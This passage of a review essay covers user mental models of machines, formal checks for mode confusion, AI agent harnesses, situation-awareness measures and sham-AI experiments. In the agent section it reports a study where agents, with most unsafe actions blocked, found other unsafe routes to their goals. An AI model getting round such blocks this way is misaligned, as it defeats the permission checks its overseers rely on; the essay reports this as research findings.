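2. For every sequence of events that is possible from both, the state it leads to from *p* and the state it leads to from *q* also belong to the same class.

The second condition covers infinitely many sequences, but a computer can check it in a finite number of steps. It lists every pair of states and marks a pair as incompatible if its two states belong to different classes. It then marks any remaining pair that some event would take to a marked pair, and repeats this step until a pass adds no new marks. The pairs still unmarked are compatible.

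For the transmission, the computer first marks every pair of modes with different speeds as incompatible. Pushing the lever up leads to medium from L1 and L2 but to high from L3, so the computer next marks L3 as incompatible with both L1 and L2. L1 and L2 remain unmarked as a pair until the following pass. An automatic up-shift takes L1 to L2 and L2 to L3, and because L2 and L3 are already marked as incompatible, the computer then marks L1 and L2 as well. The torque modes within medium are compatible with each other, as are those within high.

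The driver therefore needs to distinguish five states: L1, L2, L3, medium and high. This is three fewer than the machine's eight, but the driver still has to track every torque mode in low. Few designers would have guessed this, since L1 and L2 respond to the lever in the same way and differ only in the automatic shifts that can follow.

For machines in general, the procedure groups compatible states into sets that are as large as possible. It then chooses a collection of these sets that covers every machine state and would no longer do so if any set were removed. Each chosen set becomes one state of the user's model. Finally, the procedure simplifies the events. If an event never changes the state of the user's model, the interface does not need to show it. If several events are interchangeable wherever they occur, they can share a signal. In the coding agent, a switch of back-end model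 never changes the state of the user's model, so the agent does not need to announce it. The transmission's events cannot be simplified in either way, and its display has to report the automatic shifts.

Heymann and Degani also reduce an abstract machine with nine states and 25 transitions to a user's model with five states and 16 transitions. Two of the machine's states can each correspond to either of two states in the user's model, depending on how the machine got there. The model is provably correct, but a person might find it baffling. Heymann and Degani accept that their reduced models are not always intuitive and that one machine may have several. They leave the choice to designers.

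"Smallest" here means only that the model can't be reduced further, not that it is the easiest to learn or use. A picture with seven states that match the machine's layout may take less effort than one with five that don't. The procedure gives a lower limit on how much the user must know, and where that limit is high, the better remedy may be to change the machine. In the transmission, if an upward push from L3 led to medium, as it does from the other torque modes in low, the user would not need to distinguish those modes at all.

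### When no picture is adequate

An adequate model always exists in Heymann and Degani's setting, because in the worst case the user could learn the whole machine and watch every event. But real interfaces do not show every event. In *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, Combéfis (2013) builds on Heymann and Degani's work and asks when an adequate model can exist.

Combéfis defines a user's model as having full control if it lets the user interact with the system without automation surprises, meaning behaviour the user did not expect. The definition covers both the commands a user can give and the observations a system can produce. A second property, full-control determinism, belongs to the system itself and guarantees that a model with full control exists; training cannot give users such a model if the system lacks this property.

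Suppose an administrator could set the coding agent's "don't ask again" option remotely, with nothing on the user's screen to show it. Two users could then see the same things and press the same buttons, yet only one would get network prompts. Neither could work out whether they would get prompts, however detailed their picture of the agent. If the manual mentioned the remote setting, users would be warier but still unable to predict the next prompt. The designer has to add an indicator or remove the remote setting.

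For systems that do have the property, Combéfis gives three algorithms for generating a minimal model. One uses automata that sort sequences of events into three categories instead of the usual two. Another starts with coarse groups of states and splits them where necessary. The last adapts L*, a method for learning an automaton from queries about which sequences it allows. Combéfis tried the framework on various examples, including a large autopilot model from ADEPT, a toolset for the early stages of designing automation interfaces.

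Combéfis also distinguishes a user's actual mental model from the conceptual model that the algorithm generates, which is the mental model the user should ideally have. Designers can use the conceptual model to write manuals and training material, but users may not acquire it.

### What a proof assumes

These analyses assume a user who never misses a signal, forgets a rule or looks away. The method therefore assumes level 1 of situation awareness and checks whether levels 2 and 3 are then possible. A positive result shows that a perfectly attentive user with the right picture could keep track of the machine. It is little evidence that a tired driver could do so after an hour on the motorway. A negative result is more informative, because paying closer attention to the display will not correct a wrong picture. Even so, the method does not weight sequences by how likely they are, so an error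 state that needs twelve unusual events in a row counts the same as one that occurs daily.

The machine model can also be wrong. Bolton and colleagues point out that verification may then report problems the real system does not have, or miss ones it does have. An update that changes what the tick box does would invalidate both the proof and the user's picture.

Model checking also becomes harder as systems grow, because the number of states multiplies with each independent part. Researchers call this the state explosion problem. Thirty independent on/off settings, a modest number for professional software, give 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. Efficient ways of storing and searching states help, but Bolton and colleagues still judged that model checking could handle only systems of limited size. Continuous quantities such as speed and distance are also hard to model. At the time of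 their review, accepted for publication in 2012, techniques for combining these with discrete states could handle about half a dozen continuous variables.

Within these limits, researchers have analysed real devices. Bolton and colleagues describe studies of a Toyota Corolla's air-conditioning panel and a medical syringe pump whose interface had 54 states. Campos and Harrison set out to show how to get from each of the pump's states to every other. These studies checked only the interface, without a model of the user, so they are easier to carry out than Heymann and Degani's comparison but less informative about awareness.

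### Neural networks and the software around them

A neural network doesn't come with a list of states like the transmission's. One could be defined in principle, but it would be too long to be useful. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, a number with about 4,700 digits. There is also no known way to sort these inputs in advance into classes that matter to a user, such as "will follow the instruction" and "will misunderstand it". Many systems also choose their outputs partly at random, which violates the assumption that the same event in the same state always has the same result.

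Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has not supplied the more compact description that might have been expected of it. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms fully by breaking them down into components that people can make sense of. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that a complete account had proven difficult and that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team. Partial accounts of a network can still be valuable for catching misbehaviour, but they cannot support Heymann and Degani's proof, because it has to cover every transition.

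The software around a neural network, by contrast, can have an explicit list of states. An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, an ordinary program written by people that gives the model its tools, controls when it may use them and passes messages to the user. *MarkovSim* (2026), for example, describes a harness for running engineering simulations. Its planning agents have three states, ANALYSIS, ASK_HUMAN and ACCEPT, and each reaches ACCEPT only when the engineer approves its output. The agent that carries out the plan moves between generating, verifying and refining its work, and can stop to ask the engineer or pause after a failure.

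Heymann and Degani's procedure could in principle shorten this list. An engineer who only needs to know whether the agent is waiting for a reply could probably treat generation, verification and refinement as a single state called "working". *MarkovSim* instead uses the states to organise the agent's work and its limited memory, and does not check what the engineer believes about them.

An analysis of this layer could prove that users of the invented coding agent will always know whether a command will trigger a permission prompt. It could not show whether the command is a good idea, because that depends on the language model, or predict what the agent would do after a refusal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one experiment in which software blocked 94% of an agent's unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents then completed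 fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study in a narrow domain, but it shows how a person could know the permission rules perfectly and still be surprised by the agent.

An analyst can include the language model by treating it as a non-deterministic oracle inside a state machine, an approach that Dantas and colleagues also describe. The analyst does not try to predict the model's answers, but checks that the surrounding software behaves acceptably whatever they are. This works for a rule such as "no network command runs in Ask without approval", which the harness can enforce by itself, but not for a property that depends on the model answering well.

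Someone must also state the rule exactly. Heymann and Degani take the task specification as given, but Dantas and colleagues identify specification as the bottleneck for AI agents. On one benchmark, when language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A proof based on a mistranslated requirement would give users and designers false confidence. The survey divides the field into specifying what an agent may do, verifying its plans and enforcing the rules. None of these stages checks what the user thinks the agent may do, which was the purpose of Heymann and Degani's method.

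Some designers write the state machine into the prompt instead of the harness. *FASTRIC* (2025) gives the example of a kindergarten tutor with three states, Init, EASY and HARD, in which the student types MORE to continue or CHANGE to switch difficulty. The language model is supposed to follow this protocol, and the designer compares records of actual conversations with the protocol to check whether it did. Unlike the transmission, the tutor needs this check because the model may fail to follow a state machine written in a prompt, whereas one in a harness constrains the agent. Even a user whose picture matches the protocol exactly would be misled whenever the model departed from it.

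Researchers can also try to recover a state machine from records of an agent's actions. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automata from Agent Traces*, using twelve public datasets that covered tasks such as fixing software and customer service. They labelled each step by type, such as "search" or "edit", and created one state for each type plus a starting state. The resulting machines had 7 to 43 states, few enough for a person to study.

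On a customer-service benchmark, Cho and colleagues found that a single machine built from the runs of four language models could reproduce every step of each model's runs. They take this as evidence that, within such tasks, the harness shapes the pattern of an agent's behaviour more than the language model does. If so, users could often ignore which back-end model is running, as they can in the invented example. But a machine built from all four models' runs should fit each of them fairly well anyway. A harder test would build the machine from one model's runs and try it on another's. And even if two models can take the same kinds of steps in the same order, one may take dangerous steps far more often.

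Such a machine's omissions are the bigger problem for a user's awareness. Cho and colleagues note that observed runs alone cannot identify the process that generated them. Their method also discards most transitions observed only once, which is sensible for summarising typical behaviour but may remove the events that would surprise a user. They calculate that if each of a coding agent's 51 transitions occurs in at least one run in 100, about 693 runs would give a 95% chance of observing them all. By the same formula, if the rarest transition occurred in one run in 10,000, about 69,000 runs would be needed.

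More runs would not reveal the tick box's effect. The current state in these machines depends only on the agent's latest step, so it does not record a tick made twenty steps earlier. For the invented coding agent, the method would show that network commands in Auto sometimes trigger a prompt and sometimes don't, but not why.

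## Laboratory measurements of perceived complexity and situation awareness

Researchers have used laboratory experiments to measure how complicated machines seem to real people and how much people know about a machine while they are busy using it, but rarely both together. Formal analysis can't show either of these, although it can establish what a perfectly attentive user needs to know. One unusually clear measurement of perceived complexity used tanks of water rather than AI, and the researchers could change how the tanks were connected.

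### Six students and five heat exchangers

Li and Wieringa (2000), in *Understanding Perceived Complexity in Human Supervisory Control*, had six engineering students run a laboratory plant of up to five heat exchangers, each of which warmed a tank of water. The students had to bring every tank to its target temperature by adjusting the flow of cold water, then switch the plant to automatic control. For each session, they rated the plant's complexity from 0 to 100.

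The rating scale resembled one that psychologists use for mental effort, so it mainly measured perceived complexity in the sense of effort. Li and Wieringa's earlier account of the experiment, *Experimental Study on Human Experience of Complexity in Supervision Control* (1997), supports this reading. The students' ratings of how difficult each session was did not differ distinctly from their complexity ratings. Li and Wieringa concluded that complexity was the main source of difficulty, but the students may have treated the two questions as the same. The ratings are weak evidence of how complicated the students thought the plant's workings were, especially since Li and Wieringa had explained its configuration to them beforehand.

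Li and Wieringa linked the tanks electronically, so that adjusting one could affect another without any change to the pipes. They used four patterns of connection:

- Unconnected: each adjustment affects only its own tank.
- Cascade: effects pass from one tank to the next but never back.
- Coupled and stable: effects pass both ways, but separate controllers, one for each tank, can still steady the plant.
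- Coupled and unstable: effects pass both ways, and separate controllers may fail to steady the plant.

Two-way connections make the job harder, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a student wants to warm tank A by 10 degrees without changing tank B, and each adjustment has half as much effect on any connected tank, the strongest connection used in the experiment. If the tanks are unconnected, one adjustment is enough. If only A affects B, warming A by 10 degrees also warms B by 5, so the student cools B by 5 and is finished. If each tank affects the other, cooling B by 5 degrees also cools A by 2.5. Warming A by 2.5 to correct this warms B by 1.25, and so on. The adjustments to A add up to 10 + 2.5 + 0.625 + …, which equals 10 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or about 13.3 degrees. The student has to work this out in advance or alternate between the tanks, waiting each time for the temperatures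 to change.

The students' average ratings were as follows:

| Number of tanks | Unconnected | Cascade | Coupled and stable | Coupled and unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.2 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 38.3 |
| 3 | 30.8 | 40.0 | 49.7 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 38.3 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 39.7 | 55.0 | 57.8 | 66.8 |

With five tanks, the average complexity rating was 39.7 when they were unconnected and 66.8 in the unstable pattern. Two tanks in the unstable pattern seemed almost as complex as five unconnected ones (38.3 against 39.7) and took almost as long to bring under control (13.5 minutes against 14.3). Someone judging the plants only by their number of parts would have expected a large difference. The result fits Jordan and Rosenbaum's argument about parts that affect one another.

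Both coupled patterns seemed more complex than the unconnected one, and these differences were statistically significant. The cascade and the stable coupled pattern did not differ significantly in perceived complexity, so the experiment does not show that two-way connections always seem more complex than one-way ones.

### Where the fitted lines reach 100

Li and Wieringa fitted a straight line to the ratings for each pattern. If *n* is the number of tanks, the lines for the easiest and hardest patterns are:

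- Unconnected: perceived complexity = 5.4*n* + 14.35
- Coupled and unstable: perceived complexity = 9.17*n* + 22.38

Each extra tank therefore adds 5.4 points to the rating if the tanks are unconnected and 9.17 points in the unstable pattern. The effect of coupling is the difference between the two lines, 3.77*n* + 8.03, which grows from about 16 points for two tanks to 27 for five.

The lines also predict the number of tanks at which a plant would reach 100, the top of the scale. The unconnected line reaches it at (100 − 14.35) / 5.4, or about 15.9 tanks, the unstable line at (100 − 22.38) / 9.17, or about 8.5, and the other two between nine and ten. Li and Wieringa concluded that an operator would find a plant extremely complex if it had more than about eight strongly connected subsystems to bring under control within 30 minutes.

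These limits are much less reliable than the comparisons between plants that the students ran. The lines cover two to five tanks. For a single tank, the line for unconnected tanks predicts a rating of 19.8, but the students gave 14.3. At five tanks, all four lines lie above the actual ratings, which suggests that perceived complexity grows more slowly in larger plants. The fifth unconnected tank added only 1.4 points. If every further tank added the same amount, the rating would reach 100 at about 48 tanks, three times as many as the line predicts.

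A rating of 100 is also just the top of the scale, so ratings have to level off as they approach it. A person who gives that rating may still be able to run the plant.

The results are also uncertain because only six students took part. Their ratings for five tanks in a cascade averaged 55.0 but varied so much that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36 to 74. All six students were young men with engineering backgrounds, and experienced plant operators might have rated the same plants quite differently. Li and Wieringa do not report the order of the sessions. If the students worked up from small plants to large ones, practice may have made the large ones seem simpler.

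Li and Wieringa observe that their limits resemble those from an earlier simulation by Stassen and colleagues, in which 16 subsystems caused too much stress. But Stassen and colleagues connected their subsystems in a cascade, and Li and Wieringa's line for cascaded subsystems passes 100 at just over nine.

### Training, time limits and manual takeover

Before the main sessions, the students practised on a single tank until they stopped improving. Their average time fell from 13 minutes to 5.3, but their average complexity rating fell only from 19.3 to 14.3, which was not significant. With six people, a real drop of five points could easily fail to reach significance. Still, it seems practice can make people much faster at running a system without making it feel much simpler.

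Time limits also had no significant effect on the ratings. Students rated the two-tank cascade 26.3 with no limit, 28.3 with a six-minute limit and 30.0 with a three-minute limit, which they failed to meet. With four tanks, a six-minute limit roughly doubled the rate at which they pressed keys, but the rating was 51.2, compared with 51.7 without a limit. The paper's text and appendix are inconsistent about whether two of these sessions used a cascade or the stable coupled pattern, but this hardly matters because the two patterns had similar ratings. Some students said that a deadline motivated them, while others said it made them nervous. The ratings seem to have depended more on the plant than on how hurried the students were.

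In the last session, part of the automatic control failed and the students had to step in. They rated this 20.8, compared with 26.3 for starting up the same kind of plant by hand, and finished in 5.3 minutes instead of 9.8. Only the difference in time was significant. These results do not necessarily contradict Bainbridge's argument that automation makes critical moments harder. The students had less to do than in the manual start-up because they all took over only the failing tank and left the other to the automation. They also knew that their job was to watch for a failure, unlike a driver whose car has steered itself without trouble for months.

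None of these sessions tested what the students knew about the plant. A student who rated its complexity at 67 might have known every tank's temperature or lost track of three. The experiment therefore connects objective complexity to perceived complexity, but not to situation awareness.

### Measuring the complexity of systems and displays

Li and Wieringa could vary objective complexity because their plant had countable parts and links. Software engineers have similar counts for programs, such as McCabe's cyclomatic complexity (1976), which is the number of independent routes through a program. A program with no branches scores 1, and each simple yes-or-no branch adds 1.

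Other metrics apply to the display, and so measure apparent complexity. Xing (2008), in *Designing Questionnaires for Controlling and Managing Information Complexity in Visual Displays*, describes nine for air traffic control. They cover three stages of using a display, which correspond closely to Endsley's display, cognitive and task complexity:

| Stage | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Perception | Groups of items that the eye can take in at one glance; variety of colours and other visual features; clutter |
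| Cognition | Separate pieces of information to keep in mind; unpredictable changes; pieces of information to combine at once |
| Action | Keystrokes and mouse movements; steps in sequence; goals to pursue at the same time |

Xing lists reduced situation awareness as a possible consequence of many pieces of information to keep in mind, unpredictable changes, and long sequences of steps. This is a prediction, since the study did not measure situation awareness.

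Because the metrics require expertise to apply, Xing turned them into two questionnaires and tried both on seven instructors who knew a particular radar display. In one, the instructors chose among four descriptions for each metric, from effortless to unmanageable. In the other, they rated how far they agreed with statements about the display. Their overall ratings followed the worst individual answer more closely than the average in the multiple-choice version, but the reverse was true in the agreement version. Seven people are too few to be sure, but this difference suggests that a display with one terrible feature could seem very complex or only moderately complex depending on the form of the question.

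*Complexity of Socio-Technical Systems* (Van Aalst, Karanikas and colleagues, 2018) proposes a metric intended to cover both the system and its operator. For air traffic, the metric divides the closing speed of each pair of aircraft by the distance between them. Two aircraft closing at 0.2 kilometres per second contribute 0.02 when they are 10 kilometres apart and 0.04 when they are 5 kilometres apart. The metric adds up these contributions, divides the sum by "slack" (the staff, tools and communication available to the controller), and multiplies the result by a number from 1 to 4 for the controller's state, where 1 means planning ahead and 4 means acting at random.

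Van Aalst and colleagues call the result perceived complexity, but they calculate it without asking the controller anything. A calm controller who finds the traffic very complex would get a low score. Another problem with the formula is that aircraft moving apart contribute a negative amount, which could cancel out the contribution of a pair on a collision course. Van Aalst and colleagues suggest that incidents become more likely as the score rises above the level designers planned for, but they had not yet tested this.

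Measuring the objective complexity of a language model is harder. It is easy to count the model's parameters, which are the values adjusted during training, but a larger model is not necessarily harder for a user to predict. For an AI agent, it might be more useful to count the tools, permission states and transitions in the harness. Another possible measure is the number of states in the smallest adequate user model. That number was three for the invented coding agent, but it leaves out whatever the language model itself might do.

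For a team of agents, one could count the agents and the links between them. A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so going from five agents to ten increases the number of pairs from 10 to 45. But if each agent only passes its work to the next, ten agents have nine links. One could also count loops, such as a writing agent and a reviewing agent that keep revising each other's work, because they resemble the two-way connections between the tanks. These counts are suggestions, not an established metric, and researchers would have to test whether they predict what users experience.

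### Three ways to measure awareness

Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, describe three well-known techniques:

- SAGAT (the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique) freezes a simulation at random moments and blanks the screens. The participant answers questions about the situation, and the researcher compares the answers with the simulator's actual state.
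- SPAM (the Situation Present Assessment Method) asks questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible. An air traffic controller might take a telephone call asking which of two aircraft is higher. The time taken to give a correct answer indicates awareness, and the time taken to pick up the telephone indicates workload.
- SART (the Situation Awareness Rating Technique) asks participants to rate ten aspects of their experience from 1 to 7 after the task.

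SAGAT requires participants to have the information in mind, whereas SPAM also gives credit for knowing where to find it. This difference could be important for AI agents that can describe their own activity, because a user who has lost track of what the agent is doing might still do well on SPAM by asking it.

SART is easy to administer and can be used after almost any task, but it is a poor test of whether perceived complexity harms awareness, because one of its ten items is the complexity of the situation. The usual SART score is understanding − (demand − supply). Demand adds the ratings for complexity, variability and instability, while supply covers the attention a person has available. Suppose two operators know the same things about a plant and give identical ratings, except that one rates its complexity as 3 and the other as 6. The second operator's awareness score will be three points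 lower. A researcher comparing perceived complexity with SART scores would then find that awareness falls as complexity rises, even though the operators' knowledge is the same.

Removing the complexity item would only partly solve the problem. SART also asks about concentration and spare mental capacity, which are closely related to effort, and studies have found that its scores correlate with workload ratings. It is also a self-rating, so an operator who has not noticed an overheating tank has no reason to give a low score.

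Salmon and colleagues compared a freeze technique, a self-rating and an interview as measures of situation awareness during a military planning task. Results from the three methods did not correlate significantly with one another, and only those from the freeze technique correlated with task performance. Studies that report effects on "situation awareness" may therefore be measuring different things.

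*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, concludes that SAGAT has the best supporting evidence. In one analysis of 152 studies, SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of cases, and in 94% when limited to the 64 studies that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64%. These percentages probably make the measures look somewhat better than they are. They depend on the expected differences being real, and studies that find no difference are often harder to publish. Endsley, who did the analysis, also invented SAGAT.

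Reviewers disagree about whether stopping the task changes how people perform it. In Endsley's analysis, none of the 11 studies that tested for harm from SAGAT found any, whereas SPAM worsened performance or workload in 6 of 15 studies. Other reviewers consider SAGAT's freezes intrusive. Freezing the task is impractical for a car on a real motorway, so most SAGAT studies use simulators.

### Whether there is a correct answer to compare with

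Researchers can score a SAGAT answer as wrong only if they know the right one. In *Situation awareness* (2010), Dekker, Hummerdal and Smith question the concept's objectivism and normativism, roughly the assumptions that a situation has one true description and that people ought to know it. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker calls "loss of situation awareness" a judgement made afterwards by people who know more than those involved knew at the time.

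This objection, like the charge that the concept is circular, is much weaker in a simulator, where researchers record the correct answers when they freeze the simulation. But they still have to decide which facts matter. A skilled operator might sensibly ignore a stable tank and then lose marks for not knowing its temperature.

Researchers can reduce this problem by asking only about what the task requires at that moment. CSIRO's *Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams* (2025), an interview study by Australia's national science agency, similarly distinguishes the awareness people have from the awareness they need. Awareness can be late, lost, inaccurate or incomplete, but also excessive, which causes unnecessary mental load and fatigue. A good test would therefore not reward people for memorising everything on the screen.

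In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley replies that critics have misunderstood the three-level model. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to Dekker, accepts part of the criticism but argues that systems rather than individual people lose awareness. This view may be useful for studying a whole control room, but designers of an AI system still need to find out what its user knows.

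*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between awareness and task performance. This suggests that awareness tests measure something of practical importance, but it does not settle what awareness is.

With AI systems, the correct answer to a question is harder to establish at some levels of situation awareness than at others. At level 1, researchers can check a log to see which tool an agent was using when the simulation froze. At level 2, they may not know why it chose that tool if the reason lies inside a neural network. They could limit such questions to causes they control, such as an agent waiting because another agent has locked a file. At level 3, they could restart the agent many times from the moment of the freeze. If it asked for permission in 70 of 100 runs, the best forecast would be a 70% chance that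 it asks, and a user who was certain either way would be overconfident.

### Measuring complexity and awareness together

An experiment on AI could combine these methods by having participants supervise a simulated team of agents that plans deliveries. The researchers would vary objective complexity by using three or six agents, which would either work separately or revise one another's plans. They would vary apparent complexity by giving some participants a plain display and others a detailed one. The deliveries would stay the same in every condition, so that effects of task difficulty are not mistaken for effects of system complexity.

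The researchers would need to measure both senses of perceived complexity. Participants could rate their effort from 0 to 100 after each session and, at the end of the study, draw which agents affect which others. Leaving out real links would indicate that they underestimated the complexity, and adding imaginary ones would indicate that they overestimated it. Asking for the drawing earlier might prompt participants to look for links they would otherwise have missed.

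To measure awareness, the researchers would freeze the simulation at random times and ask about both the deliveries and the agents. The questions about the agents could be based on Boy's guide for the French civil aviation authority, which lists four things to know about another agent: what it is doing, what it has done, why it is doing it, and what it will do next.

This design could separate two problems that a single rating would not. If a team is complex and its display is detailed, participants might report great effort and miss important changes because they are overloaded. If the same team has a plain display, they might report little effort but fail to predict what the agents will do, and their drawings would show that they had not realised the agents were connected.

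The experiment would need many more than six people. It would need about 34 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions if everyone tried both. With a separate group for each condition, it would need about 64 people per group.

No study of an AI system up to 2026 appears to have measured objective complexity, perceived complexity and awareness together in this way, although some have measured parts of this. Some experiments examine what people believe about an algorithm's workings, which is one sense of perceived complexity. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, studied people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. Workload is close to perceived complexity in the sense of effort, but people can also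 have a heavy workload with a very simple system.

Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closer to the full design in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*. Their participants did a set of computer tasks at three levels of difficulty, rated their workload and answered SAGAT questions while the researchers recorded their brain activity. But the researchers varied the difficulty of the tasks, not the complexity of an AI system, and they could not tell from a workload rating whether people thought the system was simpler or more complicated than it was.

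## Experiments on what people believe about an AI's complexity

Some researchers have led people to believe something particular about an AI, then observed what those people expected of it, how much they relied on it and how well they performed. These experiments mostly concern perceived complexity in the sense of what people believe about how a system works, although some also measured effort with a workload questionnaire. None measured situation awareness, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

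### Help from an AI that does not exist

In a sham-AI experiment, researchers tell participants that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. The idea comes from medicine, where patients sometimes feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient. Sham AI is an unusually clear case of overestimated complexity, because participants believe in a system that doesn't exist.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) report two such experiments, run online, in which people unscrambled letters. The researchers told one group that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. They told a second group that a neural network would use the webcam to judge their stress from their heart rate and facial expressions, and choose puzzles to suit it. The third group expected no adjustment.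 All three groups actually got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

Among the 255 people in the analysis, only those who believed in the simple rule about mistakes expected to do significantly better than the group without help. The groups then performed about equally well, solving 71.1% of the puzzles with the supposed rule, 67.6% with the supposed webcam AI and 70.6% with no supposed help.

In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the sham webcam AI supposedly on and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but solved about 24 either way. Afterwards, they still believed they had done better with the AI. Workload did not differ significantly in either experiment.

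In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) found a small gain in performance from an imaginary AI. They flashed a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and asked participants which of two letters it was. During half of the trials, an AI supposedly used electrodes on the participants' fingers to adjust the pace of the task to their stress. With the imaginary AI on, participants answered in 604 milliseconds on average and got 90.1% of the answers right, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% with it off. Practice had a larger effect on speed, making participants 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

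It isn't clear that belief in the AI caused this gain in speed. The gain did not depend on whether participants said they had believed in the AI, which is odd if belief was the cause. But they answered after learning of the deception, which may have affected what they said.

About half of Kloft and colleagues' 64 participants had read that the AI made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, but they still tended to expect better results with it. In an online follow-up with 90 people, some participants had to show that they had understood this negative description. These participants expected less of the AI than the others did, and did not expect it to give them more correct answers, but on average they still expected to be faster and to perform better overall with it. The follow-up did not include the letter task, so it supports the finding about expectations but not the gain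 in performance.

In the newest of these experiments, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students used a computer mouse to click on targets of various sizes and distances. The researchers presented the same mouse as ordinary, as having an AI that predicted and corrected its movements, and as having an AI that responded to signals from the user's body. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated their expected performance at 3.6 with the ordinary mouse and 5.6 with each of the supposed AIs. A combined measure of speed and accuracy was almost identical for all three (5.54, 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second), and workload did not differ significantly. With only 28 participants, the experiment would probably have missed a gain as small as the one Kloft and colleagues found.

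In interviews, many of the students described effects of the imaginary AI. One liked not having to make such large hand movements, and a few said that the cursor sometimes overshot. None suspected deception. They presumably noticed ordinary variation in their own movements and attributed it to the software. This is a mistake in comprehension (level 2 awareness) of the AI.

More elaborate descriptions of an AI did not reliably raise expectations further. In the mouse experiment, the AI that supposedly read body signals raised expectations no more than the simpler one did, and in Kosch and colleagues' first experiment, the webcam AI raised them less than the simple rule did. People may expect to benefit from any AI, however complicated they think it is. None of these researchers asked participants to rate the AI's complexity, but Langer and colleagues did. Von Felten and colleagues report that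 participants in that study rated the same system as more complex and more competent when the researchers called it "AI" than when they used a label such as "computer".

Sham-AI experiments measure expectations and performance, but they also provide evidence about situation awareness, because any participant who believes an AI is running is wrong. Many participants believed this, and using the sham system did not correct them. Their error resembles mode confusion, except that the researchers caused it deliberately. The experiments can't show whether people who overestimate a real AI's complexity supervise it less carefully, because the participants had no AI to supervise.

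### Algorithms that people judge too simple

Researchers can also explain how a real algorithm works and measure whether people then rely on it more or less. Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2020), in *Keep It Mystic?*, gave participants a forecasting task and advice from a simple algorithm that was optimal for the task, but explained the algorithm to only some of them. Those participants understood the algorithm better, but they valued its advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts.

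Perhaps the explanation put people off because the algorithm was so simple. *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022) tested this by comparing explanations of a simple algorithm and a complex one that gave identical advice. Participants saw ten periods of sales for each of ten products and forecast the next period's sales. They then received an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own.

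One group learned only that an algorithm had made the forecasts. A second group learned that the algorithm averaged sales over the last ten periods. A third group read an explanation of a neural network trained on 100,000 similar sales histories, including the calculations needed to reproduce its forecast. Sales varied randomly around a constant level, so averaging was the best available method, and the network gave the same forecasts.

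The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (initial forecast − final forecast) / (initial forecast − algorithm's forecast)

For example, if someone forecasts 800 units and changes this to 900 after seeing the algorithm's forecast of 1,000, their weight on advice is (800 − 900) / (800 − 1,000), or 50%. The weight is 0% if they ignore the advice and 100% if they copy it.

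Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, an earlier version of the paper, give these averages for the 509 participants in the first experiment:

| Measure | No explanation | Average explained | Neural network explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 7 | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Complexity for the task, from 1 to 7 (4 = appropriate) | No rating | 3.02 | 4.55 |
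| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Error of the final forecasts, in units | 111.2 | 135.0 | 106.8 |

Explaining that the algorithm used an average reduced people's reliance on its advice by about 13 percentage points and increased their errors by 21%. Explaining the neural network increased reliance by about 6 points but did not significantly change accuracy. People who knew about the averaging ignored the advice completely in 42% of their decisions, compared with 23% for people given no explanation. The algorithm's own error was only 66.2 units, so copying its advice would have halved the average error of the group that understood it best.

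People may not foresee this reaction. In a survey of 450 students, about 95% said they would want to know how an algorithm that advised them worked. Haubitz and colleagues also ran an experiment in the same class, in which 541 students chose spare parts for bicycle repairs with the help of a simple algorithm whose advice was optimal. Students followed the advice 77% of the time without an explanation and 69% with one.

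More than half of the people who attempted the comprehension questions failed them and could not take part, so the forecasting participants may have been more attentive than typical users. The screening also makes it unlikely that the effect of the explanation came from people who misunderstood the task.

### The plateau curve

Some people thought an average was adequate for the forecasting task, while others thought it was far too simple. Lehmann and colleagues therefore compared how much weight each person gave the algorithm's advice with that person's rating of whether the algorithm's complexity was appropriate.

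The researchers call the result a plateau curve. For each point that people rated the algorithm's complexity below 4 ("appropriate"), they gave its advice about 15 percentage points less weight. Above 4, the curve was nearly flat, rising by a statistically insignificant 1.4 percentage points for each point on the scale. Once the researchers took these ratings into account, it no longer made a significant difference which algorithm they had explained.

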